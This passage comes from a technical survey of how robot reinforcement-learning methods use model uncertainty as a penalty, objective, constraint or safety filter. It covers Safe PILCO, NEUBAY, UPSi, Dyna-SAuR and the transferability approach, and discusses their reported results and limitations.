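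The closest test of the certainty objective's effect is an extra experiment in the supplement, in which a five-joint arm reached for a target and the reward rose smoothly as it approached. Multi-DEX did about as well as Black-DROPS at both ε = 0.4 and ε = 0. At ε = 0 the robot always runs the policy with the highest return. Exact ties are rare with a smooth reward, so the certainty objective could affect the choice only by changing which policies survived the rounds of NSGA-II, and it had no obvious effect on the reward.

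Kaushik and colleagues also compared the Pareto search with weighted sums, which can miss some of the best trade-offs. One version used fixed weights of 0.4 for novelty, 0.3 for certainty and 0.3 for return, and it never solved the first task. Another drew new random weights before each attempt. It matched the Pareto search on the first task but did worse on the drawer task. Because random weights were enough to solve the first task, much of the Pareto search's advantage there may come from varying the trade-off between attempts. They acknowledge that other weights could give different results. All the versions they compared included the certainty term.

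All of these experiments ran in a physics simulator, and none measured damage. The graphs plot the best reward found so far, which can never fall, so they would not show a drop if the arm slammed into the drawer during a trial.

### A pool of cautious and bold policies

HiP3, from *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, also treats uncertainty as an objective, but for simulated walking and running robots that first learn from logged data. Its second objective sums a certainty score, exp(−u/1.5), over the steps. The score drops from 1 to 0.37 as u rises from 0 to 1.5, but only from 0.018 to 0.0003 as u rises from 6 to 12. The objective therefore distinguishes well between familiar and slightly unfamiliar steps, but hardly at all between very unfamiliar and extremely unfamiliar ones.

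Once the pool exists, the model's uncertainty no longer affects which policy runs. At every step, HiP3 ranks the policies by their past reward in similar states, plus a bonus for those it has tried less often there, and runs the top one. On 12 tasks with altered gravity, friction, noise and rewards, HiP3 scored an average of 77.3 for return, compared with 59.4 for MBPO, a model-based method that learned each task from scratch. Replacing the pool with a single policy lowered the mean score on all 12 tasks.

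When HiP3 starts practicing a new task, its performance drops before it improves, which the paper lists as a limitation. On hardware, this drop would mean a period of poorly controlled movement. The paper reports returns but not falls, so its results don't show how dangerous that period would be.

### Steering a box around gaps in the data

In *Uncertainty Averse Pushing with Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, Arruda, Mathew and colleagues (2017) used an uncertainty penalty to plan how a robot should push a box to a goal. They argue for caution because a push with an unpredictable result can leave the box where the robot can't recover it.

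Their method plans individual pushes and does not search for the parameters of a policy. An ensemble of ten networks predicts how far the box will slide and turn. The planner takes a short sequence of pushes, makes many randomly altered copies, and uses the model to calculate the cost S of each. It then averages the alterations, giving each copy a weight proportional to exp(−S/τ), where a small τ concentrates the weight on the cheapest copies. The robot makes the first push and the planner starts again. In the notation used here, the cost of each step is

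λσ + (x − goal)ᵀQ(x − goal) + aᵀRa

The second term measures how far the box is from the goal, and the third can penalize effort. The σ in the first term combines the spread that each network predicts with the disagreement among the networks, so the penalty applies in the same way to slippery surfaces and unexplored ones.

In simulation, Arruda and colleagues trained the ensemble on 261 pushes. They had already shown that deleting the data from part of the table raised the predicted uncertainty there. Without the penalty, the planner pushed the box in a straight line through an uncertain region, but with the penalty at λ = 115, it pushed the box around that region.

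That value needed tuning. The cost function added 0.5 for each squared unit of distance from the goal, so an uncertainty of 0.0043 added as much as being one unit away. Arruda and colleagues applied the penalty for the first 150 pushes and then switched it off. They describe balancing the goal against the uncertainty as the main difficulty with this cost function.

Their alternative avoids the balance. It fixes the start and the goal, finds a path between them with low total uncertainty, and then has the planner follow that path without a penalty. Because the end of the path is fixed, the planner can't abandon the goal to reduce uncertainty. They report that separating the two steps works significantly better, but give no figures. For both versions, they show only a few plotted paths and don't report how many boxes were lost or how many pushes failed.

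They also ran the planner on a real robot, a Baxter, after training the ensemble on 326 real pushes. From two starting positions, planning with the ensemble brought the box close to the goal in eight pushes each time, while planning with a conventional physics simulator took 13 and 12. These trials show that a learned model can guide real pushing, but they did not test the penalty, since λ was set to 0.

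It was left out because detours need more room, and the software that converts hand positions into joint angles sometimes found no solution for the planned pushes. A penalty on model uncertainty doesn't account for the arm's reach, so it can direct the robot to places the arm can't reach because model uncertainty is low there.

### Choosing a gait after leg damage

Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, tested an uncertainty penalty on a six-legged robot that loses a leg, loses the lower part of a leg, or has a leg lock in place. The robot has to find a gait that still works, and nobody puts it back on its feet between trials. The whole study took place in the MuJoCo simulator.

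The model here predicts how well each of 24 candidate gaits will perform, without predicting individual movements. Before the damage occurs, Gaussian processes learn from 1,944 simulated runs to predict eight outcomes, including survival, energy use and the quality of walking at the end. The method then ranks gaits by a cautious estimate of each outcome:

L = μ − βσ

This is an uncertainty penalty with weight β, which is 0.5 for the first trial and 0.35 afterwards. The later trials also apply a threshold, prioritizing untried gaits whose cautious survival estimate L is at least 0.70. For example, a gait with a predicted survival of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.2 qualifies (L = 0.73). A gait with a higher predicted survival of 0.82 but an uncertainty of 0.4 does not (L = 0.68), although it would if β were 0.

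To test the penalty, Kim set β to zero and compared the results on 27 matched tasks. The quality score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines speed, straightness, energy use and stability.

| Outcome | Change without the penalty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality over the recovery | −0.045 | −0.083 to −0.011 |
| Quality of the final gait | −0.068 | −0.136 to −0.011 |
| Share of tasks with a very poor final gait | +0.037 | 0.000 to +0.111 |

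The first two intervals exclude zero, so the penalty probably helped the robot walk better in these tasks. The third result is much weaker because 0.037 is 1/27, a net difference of one task. Kim also removed two other parts of the method, and neither change had a clear effect.

The 27 tasks overlap with the conditions used to train the Gaussian processes, so they don't test whether the uncertainty estimates are reliable for unfamiliar damage. Kim calls the comparison a development diagnostic for this reason. A "very poor" gait, with a quality of 0.05 or less, doesn't necessarily involve a fall, since a robot that barely moves also scores close to zero. The study reports no contact forces or joint loads, so it can't show whether the penalty prevented further damage.

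Kim's main experiment used 108 tasks with legs that had not appeared in development. It compared the cautious method with one that seeks out uncertainty, choosing gaits by μ + 1.5σ after its first trial. The cautious method's final quality was 0.106 higher, and its rate of very poor gaits was 27.8 percentage points lower. This fits the idea that caution helps a damaged robot, but the two methods also differ in their inputs, what they predict and when they stop searching.

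*EMPIRIC* (2026), a robot-planning study, counts irreversible failures. Its planner uses an AI agent that writes a simulation program and estimates unknown physical quantities from experiments. In a task with balloons, the full system succeeded in all five runs. Without explicit uncertainty, it succeeded in three, and in the other two the balloon burst against the ceiling. In a task with a fan, both versions always succeeded, and the one without explicit uncertainty needed fewer steps (1,851 compared with 2,475). Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and removing all explicit uncertainty is a broader change than removing a penalty. Still, the pattern makes sense, because being wrong about a fan adds a few steps, while a burst balloon ends the task.

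### The case for dropping the penalty

Since Yu and colleagues introduced MOPO, uncertainty penalties have become common in learning from a fixed log. Ni and colleagues argue that a learner can often do without them. They used a slot-machine game to show how a penalty can keep a learner away from a better option, and they offer an explanation of why learners without a penalty usually fail.

Most methods imagine only a few steps, H, and then add an estimate Q of all the reward that will follow:

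value = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ

The learner trains Q partly on its own earlier estimates and then prefers actions for which Q is high, so overestimates compound. With γ = 0.99, Q has a weight of 0.97 after 3 imagined steps and 0.90 after 10, but only 0.08 after 256. On this view, short imagined attempts need a penalty to keep Q low, while long ones mostly replace Q with rewards the model predicts step by step.

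The model's errors compound over long attempts, and Ni and colleagues designed their algorithm, NEUBAY, largely to address that. It uses 100 networks and rescales the signals inside each one, so that the predicted state can move only a limited distance per step. It also ends an imagined attempt when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. NEUBAY therefore drops the penalty but keeps a limit on uncertainty. MOReL penalizes the policy for reaching its HALT state, but NEUBAY doesn't penalize the policy for reaching the limit, because the learner adds Q at that point as if the attempt had continued.

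A stricter limit made NEUBAY much worse. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold so that a tenth of the logged data exceeded it, imagined attempts shrank to about 1 to 10 steps. The average score on 12 D4RL logs fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and Q was far too high in the failed runs.

On 33 logs from simulated robots, NEUBAY achieved the best mean score yet on seven, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On average it trailed the best penalised or otherwise cautious methods, scoring 80.1 against 83.6 on the D4RL walking and running tasks and 64.7 against 73.3 on the similar NeoRL tasks. It did best when the log contained poor behaviour or covered a fair range of situations. On the 15 logs of moderately good but narrow behaviour, it was among the best methods on only three.

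Ni and colleagues then put a penalty back into NEUBAY, dividing the uncertainty by its average over the log so that λ means roughly the same thing everywhere. The averages below leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored about zero:

| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 logs) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9 logs) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
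| Handling objects (3 logs) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze (4 logs) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The penalty's effect varied widely between logs, which the averages do not show. At λ = 0.2, the score on one log from the one-legged hopper rose from 54.2 to 105.8, while the score on the corresponding log from a two-legged walker fell from 106.4 to 77.9. An engineer with a new robot would not know in advance whether the penalty would raise or lower the score. The comparison also favours λ = 0, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings for NEUBAY without a penalty and kept them when they added one. Li and colleagues similarly varied λ for ANYmal D.

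These results apply only partly to physical robots. Ni and colleagues argue for a learner that tries unfamiliar options and remembers what happened, but a version of NEUBAY without memory scored 75.8 on the D4RL walking and running tasks and 66.8 on the NeoRL ones, close to the full version. The walking results suggest that good returns are possible without a penalty, but they are weak evidence that a walking robot benefits from experimenting as it goes. In the mazes, however, removing the memory cut the average score from 43.2 to 1.3.

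Tuning is another obstacle. Ni and colleagues chose the values of two settings for each log by running the resulting policies in the true simulated environment, as is usual in this field. For the D4RL walking and running tasks, they tried 15 combinations per log. Tuning this way on hardware would mean running every one of those policies, including the ones that make the robot fall.

The scores are also returns, so a fall by the hopper or the walker loses only the reward for the rest of that attempt. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. That may not be enough, since such a penalty increased the number of collisions in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), a navigation study.

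## Simulation studies of certainty as a constraint

A high enough predicted return can outweigh any penalty, but not a hard limit. Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, added such a limit to PILCO. Their algorithm, Safe PILCO, limits the probability that the robot will leave a set of safe states. The engineer defines this set with physical quantities such as joint angles, so the limit is a safety constraint, but the model's uncertainty affects how hard it is to satisfy.

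### Safe PILCO's limit on risk

PILCO predicts each future state as a normal distribution with a mean and a variance. The share of that distribution inside the limits is q, the probability of being safe at that step. Multiplying over all T steps of an attempt gives the probability of staying safe throughout:

Q(θ) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Suppose a joint has to stay below 1.0 radian, and the model predicts 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The limit is two standard deviations away, so q is 0.977. With the same predicted angle but a standard deviation of 0.4, q falls to 0.69. Small risks also add up over many steps. A q of 0.977 at each of 25 steps gives a Q of 0.56, and a Q of 0.9 requires a q of about 0.996 at every step.

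In Safe PILCO, uncertainty matters only if the predicted spread reaches a limit, so the method depends on that spread being accurate even where the model has little data.

Safe PILCO uses Q both in the search and in a check before the robot moves:

1. The optimiser looks for the θ with the highest R + wQ, where R is the predicted return and w is a weight.
2. The algorithm compares Q with a required minimum. A minimum of 0.9 means a tolerated risk of 10% per attempt.
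3. If Q is too low, the robot doesn't run the policy. The algorithm increases w and returns to step 1.
4. If Q is high enough, the robot runs the policy and the new data go into the model. If Q is well above the minimum, the algorithm also lowers w, so that the next search puts more weight on performance.

The candidates still come from a weighted sum, so raising w may skip from a policy that fails the check to one that is slower than necessary, as with policies C and A in the earlier example.

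The algorithm sometimes finds no acceptable policy. In the main experiment, a simulated car had to cross a junction without hitting another car. In one of 48 runs, the algorithm never found a policy that met the minimum, so the car never ran a trained policy. That run had no collisions, but it also produced no new data to improve the model.

### Tolerated and observed violations

The table combines results from the original paper with those from *SafePILCO* (Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues, 2020), which released the method as a software package. The swimming robot has two joints, and bending either too far counts as a violation.

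| Simulated task | Tolerated risk per attempt | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction (2017) | 10% | 30 in 526 attempts (5.7%) |
| Swimming robot (2017) | 10% | 1.0 in 10 attempts, on average |
| Crossing a junction (2020) | 5% | None |
| Heating two rooms (2020) | 5% | None |
| Swimming robot (2020) | 20% | 0.4 per run of up to 12 attempts |

The average rates are all at or below the tolerated risk. Some runs of the 2017 swimmer exceeded it, since the number of violating attempts had an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The zeros come from small samples. The heating task, for example, had at most 40 attempts across its ten runs, so its zero violations are compatible with a true rate of about 7%. The count for the 2017 swimmer also leaves out the ten random attempts each run made before its first trained policy, which a physical robot would have to survive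 too.

These results test the limit on Q more than its calibration. A policy meets the limit whether its Q is 0.91 or 0.999, so a low violation rate does not show that the predicted risks were accurate.

One experiment compared runs with and without the check. With the weight w fixed at 5 and no check, the car collided in 36 of 240 attempts. With the same starting weight and a check that could raise w but never lower it, the car had no collisions in 138 attempts, but the average cost, which measures how poorly the car did its task, rose from 7.54 to 14.45. A fixed weight of 10 also prevented every collision, with a cost of 13.31, so the main benefit of the check was that the right weight didn't have to be known in advance.

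That weight is hard to guess. In the main junction experiment, fixed weights of 1, 10 and 20 led to 614, 32 and 81 collisions in 720 attempts each, so the heaviest weight was not the safest. The weight of 10 had a slightly lower collision rate than Safe PILCO (4.4% against 5.7%) but a higher cost.

### When the predicted distribution is wrong

A normal distribution usually stops being normal after it passes through nonlinear dynamics. PILCO calculates the mean and variance of the new distribution and treats it as normal, an approximation called *moment matching*. *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes* (Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can badly understate uncertainty.

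In their example, a state x between −1 and 1 becomes x⁴ at the next step, keeping its sign, and so shrinks towards zero. Any state outside that range stays where it is. If the starting states are centred on zero with a variance of 0.6, about a fifth lie outside the range, yet moment matching predicts the variance will shrink almost to zero. A stumbling robot poses a similar problem because it either recovers or falls, and a single bell curve around the recovery can fail to represent the falls.

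The proposed alternative builds a box around the predicted state at each step. If eₜ is the distance between the actual and predicted states, and Kₜ is the size of the box, then in slightly simplified form:

P(eₜ₊₁ > Kₜ₊₁) ≤ P(at least one state in the current box leads outside the next box) + P(eₜ > Kₜ)

The method chooses the smallest boxes that keep this total below a tolerance such as 10%. If every box lies within the safe set, the policy passes. Because the calculation uses the worst state in each box, it does not require the predicted states to be normally distributed.

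In a simulated task with a car on a hill, boxes meant to contain at least 90% of trajectories contained 91.6% of the 1,000 trajectories tested. For several other controlled systems, between 3.5% and 9.6% of transitions fell outside the 90% boxes. The bounds worked in these tests, but they can become very loose. In the car task, the velocity bound grew from 0.02 to 0.595 over five actions. Worst-case computing time also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and none of the tests had more than three.

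The bounds cover errors in carrying uncertainty forward but not errors in the model, since the proof assumes that the real system behaves like a sample from the Gaussian process. Polymenakos and colleagues suggest using the bounds in place of Safe PILCO's check but leave that for future work, so the violation rates in the table do not show how much the bounds would help.

### Limiting the worst outcomes while exploring

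Cowen-Rivers, Palenicek and colleagues (2022), in *SAMBA*, avoid moment matching by sampling many imagined attempts from a Gaussian process. Each attempt receives a safety cost L, which can measure how close the robot comes to an unsafe region. SAMBA limits the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) of L, which is the average over the worst attempts:

CVaR_α(L) = the smallest value, over all ν, of ν + E[max(L − ν, 0)]/(1 − α)

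With α = 0.9, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10% of attempts. Suppose 95 of 100 imagined attempts have a safety cost of 0 and the other five have a cost of 20. The overall average is only 1, but the ten worst attempts average 10. A limit of 2 on the average would allow this policy, while the same limit on CVaR would exclude it.

SAMBA minimises a weighted combination of the task's cost and the negative of the information an attempt is likely to provide, subject to the limit on CVaR. It uses two measures of information, both of which favour new states close to the existing data. Rewarding uncertainty directly would conflict with the CVaR limit, because a careful learner collects little data in dangerous areas, so its model stays uncertain about them and the reward would send the learner there.

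SAMBA enforces the limit through a penalty whose weight it adjusts during training. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues accept some violations during learning so that they don't need a safe starting controller or strong assumptions about the dynamics. They report that SAMBA reduced violations and data needs by orders of magnitude compared with state-of-the-art methods on simulated benchmarks. The comparison tests the whole system, including its data-efficient model and its exploration, so the gains can't be credited to the tail limit alone.

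### The certain set and Infoprop

Safe PILCO and SAMBA limit the danger that the model predicts, but they have no separate rule against using the model where its predictions are unreliable. Research on neural-network ensembles has added such a rule. Frauenknecht and colleagues define the *certain set* as all state-action pairs whose epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold κ₁. Imagined attempts that stay inside this set are reliable only if low uncertainty indicates an accurate model.

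Errors can still build up inside the certain set. The usual way to imagine an attempt with an ensemble is to pick a network at random for each step and sample from its prediction. The networks' disagreement then acts like extra noise and accumulates, so the imagined robot behaves more randomly than the real one. A method called *Infoprop* separates the disagreement from the system's own noise. For a single state variable, it works like this:

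1. Combine the networks' predictions into a single estimate with mean m and variance v_a, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise. This v_a is the aleatoric part.
2. Calculate v_e, the variance of the networks' means around m. This is the epistemic part.
3. Calculate g = v_a/(v_a + v_e), the share of the total variance that comes from the system itself.
4. Sample a prediction x in the usual way and move it towards the combined estimate, to m + g(x − m). The uncertainty that remains has a variance of (1 − g)v_a.

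Drawing the next state from a normal distribution with the mean and variance in step 4 gives a total variance of v_a. The imagined robot's motion is then about as random as the real robot's should be, and the remaining uncertainty measures how much the model's disagreement makes the next state harder to predict.

In the earlier example, five networks each predicted a forward speed with a standard deviation of 0.1, so v_a is 0.01. If their means are 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, then v_e is 0.0002 and g is 0.98. If the means are spread evenly from −0.3 to 0.9, then v_e is 0.18 and g is 0.05.

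Infoprop ends an imagined attempt if the remaining uncertainty exceeds κ₁ at a single step or κ₂ in total. It calculates this uncertainty as entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

This correction assumes that the networks are right on average inside the certain set. If all five make the same mistake, g is close to 1 and the attempt continues. MOReL's halting rule has the same weakness. Infoprop has performed well in simulated benchmarks and has been used to train a physical robot, the Mini Wheelbot. But keeping the real robot out of unfamiliar states requires a limit on its own actions, because ending an imagined attempt early does not restrict what the real robot does.

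### How UPSi filters actions

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) introduced UPSi, a filter between the policy and the robot. At every time step, the policy proposes an action *a*, and UPSi searches for a safe plan of 9 to 15 actions whose first action is as close as possible to *a*. The robot carries out only that first action.

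UPSi's certainty measure is Infoprop's g, averaged over the state variables. It is close to 1 when the networks agree and close to 0 when their disagreement is much larger than the system's noise. A state and action count as certain if g is at least a chosen minimum, g_min.

Because g is a ratio, it depends on the noise as well as on how much the networks disagree. In the example with means from −0.3 to 0.9, raising each network's standard deviation from 0.1 to 1 would raise g from 0.05 to 0.85, even though the networks would disagree as much as before. A noisy system can therefore pass the test with larger model errors than a quiet one.

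UPSi also has to predict where noise could take the robot. The *reachable set* after n steps contains every state the robot could be in, and UPSi encloses it in an ellipsoid around the planned path. With one state variable, the ellipsoid is an interval, and its half-width r grows like this:

rₙ₊₁ = |f|rₙ + b + e

Here f is the factor by which the dynamics stretch small differences, b is the largest effect of the noise in one step, and e allows for the error from treating nonlinear dynamics as linear over a short distance. With f = 1.1, b = 0.01 and e = 0, the half-width is about 0.16 after ten steps.

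The networks' disagreement does not appear in this formula. The ellipsoids are reliable only where the model is accurate, so the certainty constraint has to keep the plan there. The full problem is to minimise ‖a − u₀‖², where u₀ is the plan's first action, subject to four conditions:

- Every state in every ellipsoid is within the physical limits.
- Every action is within the motors' limits.
- Every state in an ellipsoid, together with the action taken there, has g ≥ g_min.
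- The last ellipsoid lies inside a *terminal set*, where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

The first condition is a safety constraint and the third is a certainty constraint. As data accumulate, the certain set and the terminal set should both grow and the filter should become less restrictive.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain every state the real system can reach, provided that the dynamics are smooth and that, inside the certain set, the networks are unbiased and don't underestimate the noise. With further assumptions, a valid plan always exists if one exists at the start. In 100,000 simulations of a cart-pole, the ellipsoids contained the trajectories throughout. The conditions were favourable because the model had learned from 30,000 attempts and the calculation used the true values of constants that are usually unknown.

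### What the UPSi benchmarks tested

The version of UPSi used in the learning experiments drops several conditions that the guarantee depends on. It leaves out the allowance e and checks certainty only along the centre of the planned path. The constraints are soft, so a plan may break them in exchange for a large penalty in the optimisation. If the solver finds no valid plan, the robot continues with the last valid one, and once that plan runs out, it carries out the policy's action unfiltered.

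The ellipsoids are also smaller than a strict guarantee would require. They cover 95% of the predicted distribution for the cart-pole and 70% for the pendulum, but only 40% for the drone. According to the model's noise estimate, the drone is more likely to be outside its ellipsoid than inside it at a given step.

The pendulum had to swing upright without entering a forbidden range of angles. The cart-pole had to move a metre to the right while keeping its pole within 24 degrees of upright, and the drone had to climb half a metre without tilting more than 10 degrees. Each method had eight runs per task. The main comparison was with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also plans with an ensemble but has no certainty constraint.

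UPSi had fewer violations than XMPSC on all three tasks, with the clearest improvements on the cart-pole and the drone, and it earned similar returns. Frauenknecht and colleagues plot the violations but don't list the totals. They do give figures for how the two filters behaved:

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
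| Training steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi (range over runs) | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, XMPSC (range over runs) | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |

UPSi found valid plans more often despite its extra constraint. It also intervened far more often, which may explain much of the reduction in violations, although some of these interventions could have been tiny.

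The certainty constraint plausibly explains the improvement, because XMPSC has nothing to stop its plans from exploiting errors in the model. But the two filters also differ in how they calculate reachable sets and which solver they use. The UPSi team tuned UPSi's settings for these tasks with a grid search, but took XMPSC's from the earlier paper, which had reported them as optimal. Running UPSi with g_min set to zero would separate the constraint's effect from these other differences, but the UPSi paper doesn't include such a run.

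The filter is also too slow for most robots. It could make up to 25 decisions per second for the pendulum but took 10 to 26 seconds per decision in the drone task. A violation in the drone task does not mean a crash, since a drone can tilt past 10 degrees and recover.

### Learning the filter in advance

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this delay by training the filter before the robot moves. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, has one policy for the task and another for the filter. The filter policy uses the current state to divide the possible actions into allowed and forbidden regions. If the task policy outputs a forbidden action, the robot carries out the nearest allowed one instead. For a cart-pole, whose only action is a push to the left or right, the filter cuts off one end of the range of forces.

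The method repeats three stages:

1. Train an ensemble on all the data so far.
2. Train a new filter policy entirely in imagined attempts, using Infoprop.
3. Train the task policy with the filter switched on, both in the model and on the robot, and add the robot's data to the log.

In the second stage, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that stays both safe and certain. The attempt ends if the robot enters a failure state, such as falling over, or leaves the certain set. In both cases the filter receives the same penalty of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 for γ = 0.99. This penalty does not apply if the attempt ends only because small uncertainties have added up.

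The filter, unlike MOReL's search, receives no task reward, so a high task return can't compensate for leaving the certain set. A filter trained only on safety might forbid almost everything, so the training also includes a small penalty for restricting more actions than necessary.

The filter's estimated value V, its expected total of discounted rewards, also indicates how long the robot can stay safe and certain:

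expected steps before failure ≥ log_γ[(1 − V(1 − γ))/2]

With γ = 0.99, a value of 0 means at least 69 steps on average, and a value of 50 means at least 138. These bounds hold for the true value in the model, but the learned estimate of V may be wrong. They apply to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate in the certain set.

Eisele and colleagues tested that accuracy in one cart-pole training run. They compared the predictions of five successive models with the simulator across two slices of the state space. The one-step error was below 0.01 for every state and action in the certain set. The model was accurate over a much larger region than the certain set, so the threshold was cautious.

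### The hundredfold fall in failures

The two main tasks used a cart-pole and MuJoCo's two-legged walker, with ten runs each. The cart-pole had to reach a point near the end of its track without hitting the end or tilting its pole more than 24 degrees. The walker failed if its body tilted too far or moved outside a set range of heights. That range also ruled out high jumps, so some failures were not falls.

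Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any of the three comparison methods. On the cart-pole, it failed at most once per run and had the highest return of the safety methods. On the walker, its return matched that of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that limits the average number of failures.

PPO-Lagrangian and the other safety method, DH-RL, do not learn a dynamics model, so they have to learn about failures from experience in the environment. The third method, Infoprop-Dyna, is a more useful comparison because it started from the same data as Dyna-SAuR and kept its imagined attempts within the region where its model was certain, but did not filter the robot's actions. It earned the highest returns but failed at least 100 times as often as Dyna-SAuR. Restricting the model to the region where it was certain was therefore not enough to keep the simulated robot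 safe.

This comparison tests the filter as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of the certainty constraint. Eisele and colleagues removed three other parts of the design in turn, including the penalty for restricting too many actions, but they did not train a filter that avoided failures and ignored uncertainty. Such a filter might exploit errors in the model, or it might do nearly as well as the full filter.

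The failure counts also exclude any failures during initial data collection. Dyna-SAuR needs enough initial data to build an accurate model around some safe behaviour, which took 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and 4 million for the walker. A stabilising controller or a partly trained policy collected these data with added noise and no safety constraint, and a random action replaced every second action. The comparison methods had the same number of uncounted steps, so the ranking is fair, but a physical walker would need a safe way to collect those 4 million steps before the filter could protect it.

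The certain set grew as intended on the cart-pole. The initial data lay far from the goal, and performance improved gradually as the filter allowed the cart to move further. On the walker, the set grew less and the return levelled off. Walker actions have six dimensions, and the filter needs the model to be accurate over a large part of that space at every state. Eisele and colleagues list slow expansion in high-dimensional systems as a limitation and suggest seeking data that would improve the model.

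## Physical robots trained with uncertainty penalties or objectives

In evolutionary robotics, an algorithm evolves controllers in a physics simulator, and an engineer copies the best one to the robot. That controller often relies on something the simulator gets wrong, such as how a foot slips. This is model exploitation, but the model is an engineer's simulator rather than a learned one. To address this, *The Transferability Approach* (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, 2013) makes the simulator's expected accuracy a second objective of the search. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes how this worked on a four-legged robot.

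### Trading distance against mismatch

The robot was built from a construction kit and had eight motors. Each motor swung in a sine wave, and two parameters set the posture and the size of the swing for all eight. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds. Ten searches run only in the simulator produced gaits that averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the robot, with a standard deviation of 425 mm.

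Because there were only two parameters, Mouret and colleagues could map the whole search space, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulator's map had four peaks, while the robot's seemed to have only one important peak. In one corner of the map, gaits that scored very well in the simulator did badly on the robot. Elsewhere, many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned ones. A search could therefore try to stay with the gaits that the simulator reproduced accurately.

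The method has two objectives, the distance covered in the simulator and the *transferability*, a prediction of how closely the robot will reproduce the simulated movement. It works like this:

1. Simulate each candidate gait and record three features: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
2. Predict the candidate's mismatch by averaging the mismatches of gaits the robot has already tried, giving more weight to those with similar features. A gait's mismatch is the difference between its simulated and real paths.
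3. Rank 40 candidates on both objectives with NSGA-II, and repeat for 200 generations.
4. Every 20 generations, run the candidate that differs most from the others on the robot, and add the result to the average.
5. At the end, discard every gait whose predicted transferability is below a chosen threshold, and take the one with the longest simulated distance.

Unlike Multi-DEX, this method also uses the second objective to restrict the final choice (step 5). Mouret and colleagues describe it as essentially maximising distance under a constraint.

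The predicted mismatch serves as u, but it is based on measured errors. Unlike a Gaussian process's variance, it immediately penalizes gaits similar to one that went badly on the robot. The drawback is that a gait unlike any the robot has tried gets a score close to the average of the tried ones, so the search avoids known mismatches but does not particularly avoid unfamiliar gaits.

Each search used about 10 trials on the robot. That can be enough because the rules about where a simulator fails are often simple, which makes them easier to learn than how far every gait will really travel. For example, many simulators make robots bounce unrealistically high, so a few trials could show that gaits with a high body position don't transfer.

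Mouret and colleagues compared their transferability search with several alternatives, running each method at least ten times. One alternative searched only in the simulator, and another followed that search with ten steps of tuning on the robot. A third searched directly on the robot with 20 trials, and the rest used a few trials to fit a model of the distance travelled on the robot. The transferability search produced gaits that travelled significantly further on the robot than those from the other methods (p ≤ 0.006), and they covered about the same distance in the simulator. They were not the best possible gaits, since about 1,500 mm was achievable both on the robot and in the simulator.

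None of these comparisons changed only the transferability objective. The search that used only the simulator lacked both that objective and the real trials it depends on. The version with ten steps of tuning is a fairer comparison because it used about as many real trials, but it still did much worse. This suggests that the benefit came from how the search used the trials, not just from having them.

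The study measured distance, so its evidence about damage is indirect. Gaits that keep the robot off balance are the hardest to simulate, and avoiding them may also have prevented falls. However, in step 4 the robot runs the most unusual gait in the population without any check that it is safe. A small kit robot may tolerate that better than a heavy one.

Later work applied the approach to other walking robots. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) used it while searching for many different gaits at once. In *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues added a prediction of transfer to the objectives for DARwIn-OP, a humanoid robot.

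### Slowing down when a collision is hard to predict

A robot that learns from experience to avoid obstacles has to hit some during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) presents an objective that encourages the robot to have those collisions at low speed. Its neural networks take a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and predict the probability that the robot will hit something during those movements. The uncertainty is therefore about collisions themselves, which may matter because penalizing a dynamics model's uncertainty increased collisions in *Learning from World Feedback*.

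The planner uses a cautious estimate of the collision probability, p, and multiplies it by the square of the speed, v:

p = L(m + λs)

cost = task cost + c·p·v²

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' outputs, and c is a fixed weight. L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If m = −2 and s = 1.5, the estimated probability is 0.12 with λ = 0 and 0.73 with λ = 2. The robot then has to slow to about 40% of its original speed to bring the collision cost back to its level at λ = 0.

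An ordinary uncertainty penalty doesn't depend on the robot's speed, so the robot can avoid it only by staying away from unfamiliar places. With this cost, the robot can enter an unfamiliar place slowly, collect data there, and speed up as s shrinks.

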